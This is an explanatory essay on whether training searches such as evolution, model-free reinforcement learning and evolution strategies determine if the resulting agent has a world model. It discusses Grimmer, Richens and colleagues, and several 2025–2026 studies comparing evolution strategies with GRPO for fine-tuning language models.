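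The participants agreed about this more than their tone suggested. One pointed out that an AlphaZero trained with an evolution strategy would still search through future positions, because the evolution strategy and the tree search work at different levels. The other mentioned Othello-GPT, which contains a model of the board although people call it "model-free", and complained that the terminology is confusing. That complaint is fair, but Othello-GPT is an awkward example because it learned from lists of moves and not from reward, so the distinction between model-free and model-based reinforcement learning doesn't apply to its training.

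Their real disagreement was over whether planners perform better. The sceptic thought that a planner would come out on top only under three conditions:

- Its model is accurate enough that the action with the best predicted result isn't just the one with the largest error.
- Nothing in the environment exploits the model's errors.
- No policy without planning is both easier to find and better for the same amount of computation.

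The sceptic doubted that all three would hold outside toy problems, and noted that even strong Go programs misjudge some positions in ways an opponent can exploit. The other participant replied that many tasks leave little room for extreme errors. For example, a rat in a T-shaped maze can only go left or right. Model-free policies can also be exploited, often more easily, and the best Go programs do plan.

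The reply is strong on the first two conditions but gives too little weight to the third. A search stops improving a product when nothing nearby scores better. If a fixed routine is easy to reach and scores close to the maximum, the search may never reach a planner. Whether this happens depends on the task and on which designs are within reach, and we can't infer either from the label "model-free".

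### "Gradient descent only follows a slope, so the network has only surface statistics"

The best-known similar argument is that language models are "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender and her co-authors used the term in 2021 for a model that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They argued this because such models learn from text alone, not because gradient descent is short-sighted. In the cruder version, people infer that the result is simple because each step is simple.

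Gradient descent uses the local slope to choose each step, but that doesn't limit what thousands of steps can build. Suppose a network has to add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 possible sums, and has room to memorise only 1,000 answers. If it memorises some common sums and guesses the rest, its error will stay high. To get the error close to zero, it has to compute something like addition. Gradient descent may not find such a solution, but if it does, it will have got there by going downhill at every step.

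If the network has room for all 10,000 answers, it might just memorise the table. The slope gives only local information in both cases, so it can't explain why one network learns a rule and the other doesn't. Results from real networks vary too. Training by gradient descent to predict moves gave Othello-GPT an accurate internal representation of the board, while training the same way to predict taxi turns produced a map with streets that don't exist. We can infer from the search that the network will tend to keep whatever lowers its error on the training data. Researchers have to examine the network to find out whether that includes a model.

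### "Capable agents need world models, so model-free training has lost its point"

*General agents contain world models* comes close to this conclusion in a passage headed "No model-free path to general agents". Richens and colleagues argue that no training method can produce an agent that generalises to long tasks unless the agent learns a world model. They write that this removes a key motivation for model-free approaches.

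The motivation goes back at least to Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations of it. Accurate models of real systems are hard to learn, and a planner with a poor model makes poor plans. Agents that act well without a model would avoid both problems, and several model-free agents that handle a wide range of tasks seemed to support Brooks's view.

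The theorem undermines the hope that a general agent can do without a model of its environment. A robot that can carry out any long errand in a house must have learned how the house works, whatever the training method. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its domain. Where such a model can't be learned in advance, the agent will have to keep learning as it acts.

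None of this counts against learning the model through model-free training, because the theorem applies equally to an agent that learned everything from reward. "No model-free path" is true if "model-free" describes the agent that training produces, but the theorem doesn't show that the training itself must use an explicit model.

The case for explicit models must therefore rest on their other advantages, and Richens and colleagues list several. Explicit models can reduce how much experience an agent needs, as in Janner and colleagues' experiment with the four-legged robot. They also allow formal planning and are easier to interpret, and some safety proposals depend on an accurate model to check an agent's plans before it carries them out.

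The recovery procedure weakens this last advantage. Richens and colleagues worry that model-free agents will become capable faster than people can model the agents' environments, and suggest extracting the models from the agents instead. If that worked on a large scale, engineers could train an agent without a model and recover one afterwards. For now it would be laborious, because every possible transition needs its own set of test goals.

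Explicit models also have a disadvantage that the theorem doesn't remove. Someone has to decide what the model should predict, and a model that has to predict every pixel of a camera image will use some of its capacity on the wallpaper. An agent that learns only from reward isn't trained to represent the wallpaper unless the wallpaper affects the reward. An agent with a narrow task may not need a world model at all, since the theorem doesn't imply that a thermostat or a myopic agent must have one. A capable general agent needs the information in a world model, but whether to train the model explicitly depends on how hard it is to collect experience and on what people want to do with the model.

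### Is evolution a kind of model-free reinforcement learning?

The search affects the product in some ways, but it doesn't determine whether the product has a model. Comparing evolution with the algorithms people often liken it to helps show what those effects are.

One forum commenter argued that evolution isn't even model-free reinforcement learning, because such methods train a network to estimate the value of states or actions, while evolution selects genotypes directly by their reproductive success. Evolution does differ in this way from Q-learning and from the actor-critic method that trained the Sokoban player, but not from all model-free methods. The basic policy gradient uses only the total reward of each sequence and the derivatives of the policy, with no estimate of value.

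A more important difference is how much feedback each process gets and when. Branwen compares evolution to running a business in which the only feedback is whether you go bankrupt. You hire people, rent shops and choose suppliers, and after billions of decisions you receive one bit of information, from which you can't tell whether the accountant or the location was to blame. But if thousands of businesses try different things, good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors.

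Learning from such feedback is slow, but bankruptcy is a reliable sign that a business has failed. A reward during life arrives much sooner but can be misleading. Sugar, for instance, tastes good whether or not the body needs it. Branwen therefore describes many systems as a slow outer process that responds to real success or failure, with a fast inner process nested inside it that learns from more convenient signals and may go wrong.

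Analogies differ on which part of machine learning corresponds to evolution. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained agent, so evolution corresponds to the engineers. The more common analogy, which Byrnes criticises, compares evolution to the training run and the brain to the finished network.

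Part of Byrnes's criticism is that the search would take too much computing. Automated search works best for algorithms that are quick to run but too complicated for people to design, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms tend to be simple in principle but slow to run, and the search has to let each one learn in order to test it. If each training run takes a week, 10,000 trials take 10,000 weeks of computing. Evolution could run so many slow trials because it had billions of years and enormous populations.

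### What a genome can pass on

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it can hold two bits, and the total is about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome were devoted to describing the brain, it would have less than one ten-thousandth of a bit for each connection.

A genome is too small to specify the complete wiring of an adult brain with all its knowledge, so evolution passes on rules for growth and learning, along with some innate responses and preferences. Gradient descent sets every weight in a network directly, so a fact from the training data can end up in the finished network without first having to fit into something as small as a genome. This difference is one reason evolved animals learn so much during their lives, while many trained networks work with fixed weights.

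The online discussion *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the sudden acceleration of human progress to the removal of this limit. For most of evolutionary history, little of what an individual learned survived its death. Culture then gave people another way to pass on what they knew, and progress became vastly faster. On this account, the limit was specific to evolution, so other searches need not produce such a jump.

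In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer estimates how much language was available to evolution. At 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years, one line of descent would have heard 730 billion words. GPT-3, an early large language model, was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The quantities are similar, but training could adjust GPT-3's weights in response to any of those tokens, while the words our ancestors heard could affect the genome only by influencing who survived and had children.

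### Selection on whole lifetimes

Since evolution responds to the outcome of a life, it can favour an animal that starts badly and learns well. Grimmer models a childhood as a series of tasks, each of which may be fatal. The chance of surviving childhood is the product of the chances at each task, so its logarithm is a sum:

log(fitness) = L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + … + L(θₙ)

Here θᵢ is the state of the child's brain at task i, and L(θᵢ) is the logarithm of the chance of surviving that task. The sum includes every stage of learning, not only the final skill. It has the same form as the objective of MAML++, a method for finding initial weights from which a network learns well.

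Suppose one animal is born with a fixed skill and has a 90% chance of surviving each task. Another has to learn, and its chances are 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% on the first four tasks and 99% on each later task.

| Tasks in childhood | Fixed skill: chance of survival | Learner: chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 61% |
| 6 | 53% | 57% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |

Selection favours the fixed skill when there are three tasks and the learner when there are six or more. It doesn't have to represent the advantage of learning, because that advantage is already reflected in the number of survivors. Grimmer also derives that a simulated Darwinian lineage follows a noisy gradient up the logarithm of fitness, which recalls the earlier comparison of selection and gradient descent.

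*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) tested selection for learning in neural networks. In each generation, every network learned a task by gradient descent and was then scored. The best networks became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights their parents had before learning, with random mutations. What a parent learned could therefore affect how many offspring it had, but not what they inherited.

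In one task, networks learned which attributes belong to which items, such as plants and animals. To reach the target, a network needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data without prior evolution and 148 after 4,000 generations. Yet before they began to learn, the evolved networks were no better at the task than networks that had not evolved. In a separate task, balancing a pole on a moving platform, evolved networks lasted about 5 steps without further training. Untrained networks lasted 7, and networks that had evolved or learned in the ordinary way lasted the maximum of 1,000.

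Someone who tested these networks at birth might conclude that evolution had achieved nothing. The reviewers for the journal *eLife* called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. They also said it remains unclear how much these models differ from earlier ones. The 4,000 generations took far more computation than the roughly 1,450 passes they saved a single network, so such a search makes sense only if many learners benefit.

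### Two searches on the same language model

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, allows a more direct comparison. Researchers can start with the same network, use the same reward and change only the search. The usual search is reinforcement learning, often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model generate several answers to a question, scores each answer relative to the group's average, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. An evolution strategy instead perturbs the weights and scores the altered models. Both searches are model-free, and neither trains a value network.

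In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues applied an evolution strategy to all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 21 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. In most cases it matched the reinforcement-learning methods with less than 20% as many evaluations.

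Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of the evolution strategy but a different one of GRPO, and GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. Both teams tested two of the same models on Countdown:

| Model | Evolution strategy, Qiu | GRPO, Qiu (best) | Evolution strategy, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
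| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both studies, while GRPO's score more than doubled. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how well each team's version of GRPO worked. Both methods' scores rose on Qwen, so the training or testing conditions probably differed too. Abdi and colleagues say the two methods scored within three to four points of each other, but the gap on the Llama model was 22 points.

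In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), Hoy, Wang and Pan compared the methods on four tasks with a newer model of four billion parameters:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | Evolution strategy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
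| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

On the most cautious reading of the three studies, the evolution strategy can compete with GRPO, and which one performs better depends on the model, the task and the settings.

### Similar scores, different weights

The networks themselves were very different. Hoy and colleagues also trained a model on the four tasks in sequence, and the evolution strategy moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did.

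The mathematics of the search explains most of this distance. At each step, the evolution strategy adds α times an average of N random vectors, weighted by their standardised scores. If a parameter has no effect on the reward, the scores carry no information about it, and it moves at random with a variance of α²/N. Over T steps and d parameters of this kind, the expected squared distance is

α² · d · T / N

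Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30. For four billion parameters, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after the 100 steps on the first task and 173 after the 400 steps on all four. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore what one would expect from a random walk, though it included the useful changes.

Despite this, networks on the straight line between the two solutions also performed well. A large random movement can be harmless to a task if most directions don't affect it, but the movement may still affect other abilities. After all four tasks, the evolution strategy's model had lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, while GRPO's had gained 0.8. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy's model gained 2.2 points and GRPO's lost 1.3.

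Abdi and colleagues found a clearer case of forgetting. Their model had almost stopped improving at Countdown after about 200 steps, but further training with the evolution strategy reduced its accuracy on an older test of common sense by about 10%. Training with GRPO caused no such decline. They attribute the decline to large changes in the weights.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. Their evolution strategy also moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO, but the models mostly kept their abilities on other tasks. Most of the weight changes were small, and the models kept most of their gains when these were reversed. Ba and colleagues suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its small training set of 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues' results suggest that training length also matters,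 because 300 steps per task damaged earlier skills much more than 100 did.

The two searches also affect the variety of a model's answers. Ba and colleagues measured how often a model was right on its first try, and how often at least one of 32 tries was right. The table shows averages over six tests:

| Model | First try: before | First try: GRPO | First try: evolution strategy | 32 tries: before | 32 tries: GRPO | 32 tries: evolution strategy |
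|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |

GRPO did better with a single try and the evolution strategy did better with many, although most of the differences were small. The evolution strategy slightly reduced the largest model's accuracy on the first try. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also argues that evolution strategies preserve a broader range of solutions than reinforcement learning.

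A population of varied models has an advantage when it gets several tries. If one model solves a problem 10% of the time and another 50% of the time, one try from each gives a 55% chance of at least one success. Two tries from a single model with the same average success rate, 30%, give a 51% chance. But the final product of an evolution strategy is a single model, and Ba and colleagues prove only that this model can keep the population's advantage under certain conditions.

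These studies compare scores, answers and weights, so they don't settle whether the two searches also produce different world models. They do show that models with equal scores can still differ. The choice of search can therefore matter if someone plans to give the model another task later or let it answer many times.

### The cost in trials, and when it stops mattering

An evolution strategy with 30 trials per step works on a network with billions of parameters, which is surprising because earlier evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more on much smaller networks. It probably works because pretraining has already given the network most of the abilities it needs. The search doesn't need an accurate slope in every direction if many different changes would improve the model.

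In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested this idea with an even simpler search. They made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, each with randomly changed weights, kept the 50 that scored best and combined their answers by majority vote. With the same training compute, this did about as well as PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies in most settings. On small models, good changes were too rare for random guessing to work.

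The comparison favors guessing in one respect, because the reinforcement-learning models gave one answer while the guessed models had 50 votes. Gan and Isola acknowledge this and attribute part of the improvement to better answer formatting. They conclude that near a strong pretrained model "it doesn't matter much which method you use".

A small experiment by Gan and Isola helps to explain why. They trained simple networks to continue curves and then changed the weights at random. In a network with no pretraining, the changes had almost no useful effect. In a network that had learned many kinds of curve, different changes produced different plausible continuations, and some fitted a new straight line well. A network that had learned only straight lines was already so good at them that random changes couldn't improve it. How well a blind search works therefore depends heavily on what the network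 learned in an earlier search.

Each trial can still require a lot of computation. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies often need many hours on graphics processors. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that makes the random changes simpler. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary noise requires about 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL can instead multiply one random column by one random row, which requires 8,192.

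Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that at this size the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the variance of the estimated slope, if the reward is nearly linear close to the current weights. They also developed a version that needs one evaluation per random direction instead of two. Given equal running time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments and significantly worse in none.

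### Which level each property belongs to

Many claims about evolution or reinforcement learning use a single word for something that the search and the product can each have to a different degree. A slow search can produce a fast learner, for example, and Midler and Vazquez's networks needed thousands of generations to become one. The table separates four such properties:

| Property | Belongs to | In the search | In the product |
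|---|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | Both | How many candidates it has to try before it finds a good one | How much experience the agent needs to learn something new |
| Foresight | The product if it plans; the search if it judges candidates before trying them | A surrogate predicts how a wing will perform before the simulation | A chess program rejects a move because of what would follow |
| Speed of adaptation | Both | How many generations or weight updates a new task requires | How soon the agent changes its behaviour within a lifetime or episode |
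| Generalisation | The product, though the search influences it | The search, its data and its starting point affect which of several equally good products it finds | How well the agent handles goals and situations it has never met |
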